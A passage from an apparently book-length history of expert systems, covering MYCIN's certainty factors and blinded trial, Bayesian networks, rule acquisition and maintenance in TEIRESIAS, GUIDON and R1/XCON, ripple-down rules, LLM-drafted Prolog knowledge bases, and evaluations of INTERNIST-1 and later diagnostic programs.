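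MYCIN also did well in a blinded trial, but good performance doesn't show that its CFs were right, since the program might have done equally well with other numbers. Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this in 1979 by running ten meningitis cases from MYCIN's formal evaluation with the rules' CFs rounded to coarser and coarser scales. With five intervals, for example, every positive CF became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

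| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases (of ten) with the same list of organisms as before | Cases (of ten) with the same treatment as before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |

Even when the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, the recommended treatment stayed the same in seven of the ten cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. MYCIN's chains were short and often started from certain facts, so multiplication had little effect. Often only one rule supported a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. A single drug can treat many organisms, so the list of organisms could change without affecting the prescription.

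This is good evidence that MYCIN didn't depend on finely tuned numbers, but much weaker evidence about independence. Rounding moves some CFs up and others down, so the errors partly cancel, whereas counting the same evidence twice always pushes in one direction. The test also compared MYCIN only with itself, on ten cases, so it doesn't show whether either version was right.

Schocken (1987), in *On the Rational Scope of Probabilistic Rulebased Inference Systems*, suggested another reason such programs succeed. Experienced knowledge engineers break a problem into many intermediate conclusions, which makes the remaining pieces of evidence more nearly independent. In the alarm story, for instance, both calls support "alarm" instead of supporting "burglary" directly. Schocken also thought that most people who used commercial tools ignored the independence problem, but admitted having no firm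 evidence for this.

Adams thought that short chains and simple hypotheses had protected MYCIN, and that the model could not do as well in many other fields. That seems right, because MYCIN's stability depends mostly on facts about infections and antibiotics. Someone who uses the same arithmetic for another subject has little reason to expect the same stability.

### PROSPECTOR and Bayesian networks

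PROSPECTOR, a program for assessing mineral deposits, followed probability theory more closely than MYCIN did. Its builders at the research institute SRI attached likelihood ratios to the rules and gave each hypothesis a starting probability. A likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so PROSPECTOR's totals didn't cluster near 1 as MYCIN's did.

The starting probabilities could also contradict an expert's other figures. Suppose an expert says that the filter is clogged in 80% of cases with low pressure and 10% of cases with normal pressure, and that the pressure is low half the time. The filter must then be clogged in 45% of all cases. If the expert gives 20% as the starting probability, the figures are inconsistent, and a program that applied Bayes' theorem strictly would raise the probability from 20% to 45% before anyone had read the gauge. According to Heckerman, experts often gave PROSPECTOR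 inconsistent figures like these, so its builders used an updating method that departed from Bayes' theorem. PROSPECTOR also multiplied ratios, so it needed independent evidence as much as MYCIN did.

A Bayesian network, or belief network, lets its builder state which factors depend on which. It consists of a diagram, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each factor. Holmes's network has arrows from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", from "alarm" to each telephone call, and from "earthquake" to "radio report". A missing arrow means that one factor doesn't directly influence another. The network has no arrow from "burglary" to "Watson calls", because a burglary affects Watson only by setting off the alarm. If Holmes suspected Watson of being the burglar, the network would need that arrow.

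The table for "alarm" has four entries, one for each combination of its two possible causes. In Heckerman's figures, the alarm rings with probability 0.95 if there is only a burglary, 0.2 if there is only an earthquake, 0.96 if there are both and 0.01 if there is neither. A burglary has a probability of 1 in 10,000 to begin with. Here are the results of working through the network and the five rules:

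| What Holmes has heard | Probability of a burglary in the network | CF for a burglary from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Both calls | about 1 in 630 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the radio report | about 1 in 1,700 | 0.99 |
| Only the radio report | 1 in 10,000 | 0.94 |

The network and the rules agree on the two calls. A CF of 0.94 corresponds to a ratio of about 16, and the network's probability of a burglary also rises about sixteenfold, though it remains tiny because burglaries are rare. They differ on the radio report. In the network, the report lowers the probability if there have been calls and doesn't change it if nobody has called, without a special rule for either case.

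Networks also let experts give figures in the direction they find easier. Physicians would rather estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease. The first figure is fairly stable, while the second changes whenever the disease, or another disease with the same symptom, becomes more common. MYCIN's rules had to run from evidence to conclusion, so its specialists had to estimate how strongly the evidence pointed to each conclusion, which is harder.

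Networks need more numbers and more computation than rules with CFs. Holmes's network needs 12 probabilities for six yes-or-no factors, which is more than the five CFs but far fewer than the 63 probabilities needed to cover every combination without a network. A factor with ten possible causes needs a table of 1,024 entries, unless the builder can calculate them from the effect of each cause alone. Kim and Pearl found a way to do this in many situations. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that the extra work is usually less than the work of writing rules for all the combinations. If Holmes remembers that it is April 1 and that the caller may be playing a prank, the builder adds one factor and revises one table, while the equivalent rule base would double in size.

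A network's conclusions still depend on whether its arrows are right. If the mechanic draws the gauge and the pump-house dial as separate effects of low pressure and leaves out the sensor they share, the network will count a faulty reading twice, just as the rules did. But the mistake is now a missing arrow in a diagram, which another mechanic could notice.

*From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* (Heckerman and Shortliffe, 1992) sets out the limitations of certainty factors, the method used in MYCIN, and calls belief networks a promising approach to building expert systems in practice. Shortliffe was one of the inventors of certainty factors.

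## Writing, explaining and maintaining the rules

Experts have to supply the rules of an expert system, as they do the arrows of a Bayesian network, and they seldom get either right on the first attempt. Much of the work of building a system is finding the errors in its early versions.

### From interview to rule

Suppose a knowledge engineer wants the pump program to diagnose strange noises. The work might go like this:

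1. The engineer asks what it means when a pump is noisy, and the mechanic replies that the bearings have worn out.
2. The engineer drafts rule B1: IF the pump is noisy, THEN the bearings are worn.
3. They try the draft on a breakdown from last month. The program blames the bearings, but the mechanic remembers that they were fine. Weeds had half blocked the inlet, and the pump was cavitating, which means that bubbles of vapor were forming in the water and collapsing inside the pump.
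4. The engineer asks what was different that day, and the mechanic mentions the low pressure at the inlet. B1 gets a second condition, that the inlet pressure is normal. A new rule, B2, covers the other case: IF the pump is noisy AND the inlet pressure is low, THEN the pump is cavitating.

The mechanic already knew about cavitation but didn't think of it when answering the first question. Now that they are discussing it, the mechanic adds that cavitation pits the impeller, the spinning part that drives the water. This gives the engineer a third rule that nobody had asked for.

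In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes building most of R1 this way. R1 configured some orders, and experts at Digital reviewed the results. Whenever they found a problem, they and McDermott worked out under what conditions R1's action was wrong and what it should do instead. Early on, each conversation yielded several rules. One corrected the mistake, and the others dealt with situations the expert associated with it.

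### Asking why and how

An expert who wants to correct a program and a physician who is deciding whether to follow its advice both need to see how it reached its answer. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and the people who consult a program are more likely to accept it if it can explain its actions.

MYCIN's explanations came from a record of its steps. A backward-chaining engine asks the user a question to settle a condition in a rule, so it can answer "why?" by displaying that rule. If the caretaker types WHY when the pump engine asks for the inlet pressure, it shows P2 and notes that it has already established an obstruction. A second WHY moves one step up the chain, to P3 and the advice about cleaning the filter. HOW moves down the chain. If the caretaker asks how the program concluded that the flow path was obstructed, it shows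 P1 and the two answers that satisfied it.

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about a patient with meningitis. Question 23 was whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defenses against infection. The physician typed WHY three times, and MYCIN displayed three rules in turn:

| Rule | IF | THEN |
|---|---|---|
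| 343 | the patient is not a compromised host | the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| 395 | the patient is not immunosuppressed | the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| 543 | the patient has bacterial meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids | the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) |

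The physician then answered "no" to question 23. After the consultation, the physician asked how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received corticosteroids, which are drugs that suppress the immune system. MYCIN cited rule 395 and question 23. A physician might well want to correct this, because MYCIN had ruled out steroids with complete certainty from a general answer about the patient's defenses, without asking about the drugs themselves. The explanation would also give a physician who had forgotten about a steroid prescription a chance to remember it.

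### Repairing a rule with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis, who developed these explanation commands, also wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that let a specialist correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) treats explanation as a prerequisite for this, since experts must find out what a program already knows before they can add to it. (The program is named after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*.)

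Suppose the mechanic uses a program like TEIRESIAS to correct the first version of B1:

1. The mechanic points out that "bearings worn" is the wrong conclusion for last month's breakdown.
2. The program displays B1, which produced that conclusion, along with the facts it used. If one of those facts were false and had come from another rule, the program would go back to that rule and repeat this step.
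3. The mechanic accepts the facts and rejects the rule, then types a corrected version in English. The program translates it into its internal form and displays the translation for approval.
4. The program compares the corrected rule with similar ones and suggests anything that seems to be missing.
5. It runs the case again to see whether the conclusion is now right.

This is the same search that traced the shut-valve error to P2, and a person still has to judge whether each statement is true. The program keeps track of which statements and rules led to the conclusion, which helps a great deal when there are dozens of rules.

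For the comparison in step 4, TEIRESIAS used "rule models", which were automatically generated summaries of patterns in the existing rules. If most rules about worn parts mentioned the pump's age and the new one didn't, the program could offer to add a condition about age. The suggestion might be a useful reminder, or it might only reproduce a habit of whoever wrote the older rules. A successful rerun shows only that the correction fixed one case. Somebody has to rerun the other cases to find out whether it spoiled any of them.

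### What a trace leaves out

Clancey found out how little these explanations could teach when building GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules with medical students.

One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A student who asks for the reason gets the rule back. The reason itself has several steps:

1. Tetracycline settles in a young child's developing bones and teeth, through a chemical process called chelation.
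2. This permanently discolors the teeth.
3. People regard blackened teeth as an undesirable change to the body.
4. So physicians should avoid giving the drug to young children.

None of these steps was in the rule base. MYCIN could choose a drug without them because they are the same for every patient, so a rule can go directly from the patient's age to the advice.

Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. Physicians avoid giving tetracycline to children under eight because it can stain developing permanent teeth, but stained teeth matter far less if a child may die of an infection that only tetracycline would cure. Physicians do give doxycycline, a related antibiotic, to young children with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which can be fatal. Knowing the reason for the rule also lets them see that the age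 of eight is an approximate measure of how far the teeth have developed. A program that has only the rule can't work out when to make an exception or that the age limit is approximate.

It would have been hard to collect the reasons along with the rules. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave slow and tentative answers. Some rules need little justification because they state an everyday fact, such as "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant," or apply a definition. Rules about causes are harder to justify, and there is no natural place to stop explaining them. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon involves the theory of chemical bonds.

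Clancey suggested stopping at an idea the listener already accepts. To demonstrate this, he wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as parts of a standard story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule linked alcoholism to a certain kind of bacterium. The program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defenses.

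A satisfying explanation can still be false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. By the time Clancey wrote, biologists had discredited this explanation, but low glucose was still a good sign of the disease, and the explanation still helped students remember the sign.

Other knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, so that the program wouldn't ask about a small child's drinking. A trace lists both conditions but doesn't show that the age check is there to determine whether to consider alcoholism. MYCIN also tried the rules for each subgoal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another because the first question's rule had a lower number. Clancey later recalled learning from experience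 that building a knowledge base took more than generating rules and throwing them together.

The engine records its steps as it performs them, so the trace shows which facts and rules produced the conclusion, and anyone can check that each step follows from the ones before. This check verifies the third premise of the earlier argument about true conclusions, that the steps preserve truth. The trace also lists exactly which facts and rules must be true for the first two premises to hold.

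The trace that HOW displays is not evidence that the rules in it are true. When the valve was shut, HOW would have displayed rules P1 and P2 and three accurate readings, but the caretaker would still have opened the filter and found it clean. A trace also can't include a rule that nobody wrote. In the cholera case, a physician who typed HOW would have seen reasonable rules about antibiotics but none about fluids.

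### R1 at Digital

R1 shows what happens to a rule base after its builders hand it over. Digital let customers choose from about 400 components for a VAX-11/780 computer, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Several attempts to configure them with ordinary programs had failed. In December 1978, McDermott and a colleague from Carnegie Mellon proposed using rules instead. The manager responsible wouldn't pay for this without evidence that it could work, so McDermott built a prototype of R1. He used two manuals and had help from a Digital engineer who had already divided the job into subtasks. The prototype took about three months of work and had about 250 rules. It configured simple orders correctly.

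The R1 prototype could not handle complex orders. Judging from its mistakes, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed and that adding the rest would take four or five months. The guess turned into a commitment to get at least 75% of orders right by the end of September 1979, and McDermott met it with a day and a half to spare. By then R1 had about 750 rules. A third of them had been in the prototype and covered the basic task, and the rest had been added for special situations.

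That autumn, six experts checked R1's output for the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details that the people who configured systems didn't normally work out. If each mistake was in a different order, R1 got 38 of the 50 right, or 76%. The test slightly favoured R1, because the experts checked the orders in groups of ten and Digital and McDermott corrected the program between groups, so later orders went to a better program.

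Digital began using R1 in January 1980 and expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. Instead, from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports into five categories: wrong component descriptions, incorrect rules, missing rules, input errors and mistaken reports. The five categories were about equally common.

This performance disturbed many people at Digital, but it may have been no worse than in the test. Only the first three categories are faults in R1 or its database. If they accounted for three-fifths of the reports, and each report concerned a different order, R1 was at fault in about 24% of orders, the same rate as its 12 mistakes in 50 test orders. The comparison is rough because staff may have missed some mistakes and orders had become more complex. Still, the test gave little reason to expect 90%.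 McDermott concluded afterwards that R1 was still very inexperienced, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

One complaint in July 1980 was about R1 adding missing parts to orders, as its builders had intended. About 20% of orders lacked a part that other parts needed, and Digital had wanted a configurer largely to add those parts. But the factory didn't add parts without the customer's approval. It assembled what it could from the original order and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams showed which orders were incomplete, but the technicians couldn't build from those diagrams.

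Nobody had put the factory's procedure into the specification, so R1 would have passed a test against the specification. The repair took less than a month of one person's work. The repaired R1 still completed each unfinished order, but then configured it a second time without the components whose prerequisites were missing.

Adding rules one conversation at a time had also left the program convoluted. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5. The new version could do more, with about 500 rules instead of 750. About 100 of the old rules had checked whether R1 had finished a subtask, which proved unnecessary, and another 50 had looked up details that OPS5 could handle more simply. The team cut about 150 more by removing repetition and replacing groups of special rules with general ones.

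By December the total had risen to about 850. The additions included about 50 rules for unfinished orders, 100 for customers' special requirements, 100 for arranging the cabinets in a room, and 100 for gaps found through the problem reports. McDermott notes that the abilities to handle unfinished orders and special requirements were completely unplanned, yet adding them required almost no change to the existing rules. Speed was a bigger problem. The second pass, larger orders and a move to a different computer had raised the average processing time for an order from 2.5 minutes to about 15, and Digital wanted less than two. Forgy, the main designer of the OPS languages, was rewriting the engine to fix this.

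Digital, which called the program XCON, then had to maintain it without McDermott. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes the change from the company's side. Most of the maintenance group were engineers with no expertise in AI. They became proficient in OPS5 in about three months, but they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over the program, which by then had about 1,000 rules. Knowing which rule to add was evidently harder than learning how to write one. XCON later grew to 2,500 rules, and Digital set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for such work. Polit thinks that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

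*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. XCON's rules often combined knowledge about components with conditions that served only to make the rule fire at the right moment. In RIME, programmers stated a rule's role separately, such as proposing the next step or choosing between proposals. Clancey had found the same kind of implicit knowledge in MYCIN and had also recommended making it explicit. Many of the rules would still have needed changing, though, because Digital kept releasing new products. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while the successor was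 still being built, so they could judge only the language's potential.

Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon*, give the figures that people usually cite for XCON's success. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The accuracy is plausible after six years of daily corrections. The savings are harder to judge, because they depend on what Digital would have spent on configuring the same orders by hand and fixing the mistakes. Both figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than McDermott's counts. Digital clearly thought the approach was worth continuing, since its engineers went on to build a group of related systems and reviewed a decade of that work in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*.

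### Knowledge that experts can't state

Feigenbaum called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck in building expert systems. Developers could reuse an inference engine for other subjects, as they did with MYCIN's, but each new subject took many hours of a specialist's time.

R1's history shows one cause of the bottleneck. Its experts apparently supplied missing knowledge only when a mistake showed them what was missing. They also couldn't reliably tell when they had finished. They swore that they had nothing more to add on two subtasks, so McDermott wrote these as ordinary procedures instead of rules, but the experts were wrong.

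Some expert knowledge can go into a rule once somebody finds the right question to ask. Other knowledge is harder to capture because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966, people know more than they can tell. A village mechanic may be able to tell worn bearings from cavitation by ear, and be right nearly every time, but can say only that the bearings "sound drier", which isn't enough for a knowledge engineer to write a usable condition.

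Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, applies this idea to large language models. The main argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set of human-readable rules could completely describe what a language model does.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
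4. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

This argument depends heavily on loosely defined terms. The history in step 3 concerns expert systems that people have built, but the proof needs a claim about every set of rules that anyone could write. A language model is itself a program that adds and multiplies numbers according to fixed instructions, and someone could in principle write out each instruction as a rule. The result would be extremely long and would teach a reader nothing, but every line would be readable, and together the lines would do whatever the model does. Cheng could reply that "human-readable" means that a person can understand the whole set. The argument would then support the weaker but quite plausible conclusion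 that no set of rules short enough to understand can do everything a language model does.

Step 3 is also too strong. In the database test described earlier, checks compiled from the rules did far better than GPT-5.5. And even if rules miss some of a model's capabilities, other capabilities are valuable too, such as working out a family's tax credit, which rules do well.

Cheng also suggests why some knowledge is hard to put into words, using a Chinese parable about 2,300 years old in which Cook Ding carves oxen with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, which depended on the angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that no number of if-then rules can capture quantities that continuously affect one another, because the rules are discrete.

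Cheng argues against the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that physics can in principle explain a skill such as riding a bicycle, but that people can't calculate quickly enough to use the explanation. Collins seems right about what rules can express, because a rule can contain an equation, and engineers routinely use equations to describe continuous motions that affect one another. Language models are discrete too, since the computers that run them store each number with a limited number of digits. But Cheng is right that interviewing the cook wouldn't produce the equations, and an apprentice couldn't carve with them. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle to writing rules by interview, whether or not the rules exist in principle.

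### Exceptions, examples and machine drafts

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed ripple-down rules in the late 1980s, after years of maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests. They had found that experts are better at justifying a conclusion in a particular case than at stating rules that hold everywhere. In their method, the expert corrects the program's wrong answers in individual cases. Each correction becomes an exception to the rule that produced the error, the rule itself stays unchanged, and the program stores the case that led to the correction.

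The first version of B1 is IF the pump is noisy, THEN the bearings are worn. The program has stored it with a breakdown from January, when the inlet pressure was normal and the bearings were worn. In March the pump is noisy and the inlet pressure is low. The program diagnoses worn bearings, but the mechanic diagnoses cavitation. The program displays the two cases side by side, and the mechanic, who must pick a difference between them, picks the inlet pressure. The program then attaches an exception to B1: EXCEPT IF the inlet pressure is low, THEN the pump is cavitating.

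The engine tries this exception only after B1 has fired, so the exception can't interfere with rules elsewhere. The January case keeps its correct diagnosis because the mechanic had to choose a condition that case doesn't meet. A specialist can therefore add rules safely, at least for the stored cases, without understanding the whole rule base. A pathologist at a Sydney hospital built a system of about 2,000 rules this way in the 1990s, without a knowledge engineer.

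One drawback of this method is that when several rules need the same exception, the expert may have to add it to each one separately. The method also seems poorly suited to XCON, where rules went out of date as products changed, because exceptions would accumulate on rules that no longer applied to anything. And if the mechanic can hear the difference between two cases but can't put it into words, the program has no condition to add.

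Learning from data can get around that last problem. The mechanic only has to label a few hundred recordings as "bearings" or "cavitation", and a learning program may then produce rules that tell the two groups apart. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared an expert's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a program had learned from examples. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first for more than 97% of the test plants, and the expert's rules did so for about 72%.

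That example involved one crop with good records of its diseases. When Digital released a new component, by contrast, there were no past orders to learn from, but the engineers who designed it already knew where it would fit. Learned rules can also be hard for an expert to check. A rule that identifies cavitation from the share of sound above a certain pitch may work very well, but the mechanic doesn't know how pitch relates to cavitation and can judge the rule only by its results.

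Language models offer a third remedy, because they can draft rules from what people have already written. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that does this in Prolog, a programming language made up of logical facts and rules. The user enters a topic, such as Plato, and sets two limits, one on how many related concepts to request at a time and one on how many steps to go from the original topic. The system then works as follows:

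1. It asks a language model for concepts related to the topic and for the relations between them.
2. It writes each answer as a Prolog statement, such as one recording who wrote a book, and keeps the model's explanation beside it as a comment.
3. It repeats this for each new concept until it reaches the limits.
4. It removes duplicates and checks that the file follows Prolog's grammar.
5. A human expert reads the statements and corrects them.

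To measure accuracy before any corrections, the researchers chose 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy. For each topic, they picked ten random lines from a file of almost 300 and checked them against encyclopedias and academic sources. They found that 99.2% of the 250 lines from Claude Sonnet 3.7 were correct, as were 99.6% of the 250 from GPT-4.1. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

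Garrido-Merchán and Puente also compared 76 of GPT-4.1's statements with Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Only 36 matched. Most of the other 40 failed because of errors in the comparison, such as using the entry for a 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. After the researchers corrected these errors and set aside statements they couldn't confirm or refute using Wikidata, 60 of the remaining 62 (96.8%) were right.

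These results are good, but they come from an easy version of the task. Most of the statements were encyclopedia facts, such as when a writer was born, and few resembled "IF the inlet pressure is low, THEN the filter is clogged". Some of the sampled lines were only Prolog housekeeping. The study also measured whether the statements were true but not what was missing, and P2 and P4 failed because of missing conditions. By the earlier argument about failure rates, even with an error rate of 0.8%, a conclusion that depends on ten such statements could be wrong up to 8% of the time.

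With 30 concepts at a time and one step from the original topic, the system drafted about 900 facts in two minutes for an estimated 35 cents. An expert who spent one minute checking each fact would need 15 hours, so checking is the bottleneck. An expert who has just approved 200 correct statements in a row also may not read the next one very carefully.

A language model would still have helped with B1. Pump manuals discuss cavitation, so the model would almost certainly have suggested it as a cause of noise at the first interview. But the village's pump has rattled harmlessly ever since somebody lost a bolt from its cover. That isn't in any manual, so the engineer will learn it only by asking the caretaker.

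## Measured performance, and the rise and decline of expert systems

A rule base can handle every case its builders remember and still fail on a new one. MYCIN's builders formally tested it three times. For each of the first two tests, specialists read its advice on 15 patients with bacteremia and approved about 75% of it. This disappointed the builders, who wanted at least 90% approval before physicians used the program. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and one complained that it lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Also, nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of each other's advice.

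### The blinded trial

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describe the third test, which dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten patients from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. Each case had ten prescriptions. MYCIN produced one from a summary of the patient's record, and eight people at Stanford each wrote one from the same summary, with as much time and as many textbooks as they liked. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received.

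Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each patient, they wrote down their own choice and rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist rating it considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

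| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
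| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest of the ten prescribers, with 65% against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. Chance would rarely produce differences as large as those among the ten, but they don't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The best faculty member was only two ratings behind. Each patient accounts for eight of a prescriber's 80 ratings, or ten percentage points, so replacing one patient could have erased MYCIN's lead over the faculty average. The trial is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists when both worked from the same written summary.

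Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. They couldn't easily have used more, since each evaluator already had 100 prescriptions to rate.

MYCIN failed to win over most of the evaluators in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone:

- For meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators also chose penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's choice.
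- For a group B streptococcus, most evaluators chose ampicillin and gentamicin.
- For *Listeria*, most evaluators chose a combination of two drugs.

MYCIN's treatment covered the organism in all three cases, so the dispute was over how cautious to be before the diagnosis was certain.

### Agreement as a measure

The last column of the table scores each prescription by whether it covers the organism that the laboratory eventually found, but this score does not penalize unnecessary drugs. MYCIN has a perfect score, and so does the treatment the patients actually received, partly because the county hospital's physicians prescribed so many drugs. They gave two or three in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A physician who prescribed everything would rarely miss an organism, but would expose patients to unnecessary side effects.

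A sensible prescription can also fail to cover the bacterium a patient turns out to have. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the example of a program that prescribes for four likely bacteria, after which the culture grows a rare fifth one that no expert expected. It would be odd to call the program wrong for that. The builders had also ruled out patients' recovery as a measure, so they relied on experts' judgment.

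The evaluators' judgments weren't entirely consistent. In 1979, Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reviewed the 800 ratings. In 15 of them, an evaluator had rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in another 22, had rated identical treatments of the same patient differently. Letsinger suspected that some evaluators had considered doses, though their instructions were to judge only the choice of drugs.

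Letsinger also scored the evaluators by matching each evaluator's own choices with prescriptions that the others had rated. Four of the eight evaluators scored higher than all ten prescribers, including MYCIN. MYCIN therefore performed as well as the Stanford faculty, but probably not as well as the best specialists in the country.

### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

The builders had intended from the start to try MYCIN on hospital wards, but never did. They stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978, before they published the trial. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, gives several reasons.

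A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions, and the physician had to type the answers. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but connecting the machines would have cost too much for a research project. Few physicians wanted to type, and most would rather telephone a specialist. The program also needed a kind of computer found in laboratories but not on wards, and it covered only a few kinds of infection.

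The project also had trouble getting money, because medical funding agencies wanted a finished product and agencies that funded computer science weren't interested in infections. After the first three years, only the computer science side had funding, and by 1977 the medical collaborators were leaving.

The builders later admitted that they had naively believed in the "better mousetrap" theory, that the world would adopt a program if it was good enough. For ONCOCIN, their next medical system, they chose a clinic where physicians already recorded each visit on a standard form, so that the physicians could use the program as part of their usual work.

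### Broader tests of diagnosis

INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. It stored specialist knowledge explicitly, mostly as disease profiles rather than if-then rules. Its builders spent 15 person-years writing profiles of more than 500 diseases, each with a list of findings. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often the disease produced it. The program added up points for and against each disease and compared the leading candidates.

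*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 difficult cases that a medical journal had published in 1969. Pathologists had confirmed most of the diagnoses, so this test relied less on opinion than MYCIN's did. The patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-1 identified 25, the hospital's clinicians 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in the journal 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients didn't have, while each group of physicians named 13.

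These conditions favored the program, because the researchers had gone through 42 cases and dropped every one with a major diagnosis that wasn't among its profiles. They estimated that the profiles covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program did equally well on all the diseases it had profiles for, its score on unselected cases would be about 42% instead of 58%.

INTERNIST-1's most common mistake, made six times, was to give a finding the wrong explanation. For example, it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. The disorder's profile listed causes and effects without distinguishing them. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

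By the 1990s physicians could buy programs of this kind. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a successor to INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases of real patients and listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable for each. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs. On average, the programs suggested less than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists, but each also suggested about two more per case that the experts hadn't thought of but agreed were relevant. Such a program is more useful for reminding physicians of possible diagnoses than for judging which is correct, provided they can ignore its irrelevant suggestions.

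DXplain, which dates from 1984, could still compete with language models in 2025. In a study of 36 cases described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis*, it listed the correct diagnosis 72% of the time when given laboratory results, compared with 64% for ChatGPT and 58% for Gemini. Without laboratory results, the scores were 56%, 42% and 39%, respectively. DXplain's lead over ChatGPT with laboratory results amounts to only three cases, and the researchers worked at the hospital group that developed DXplain.

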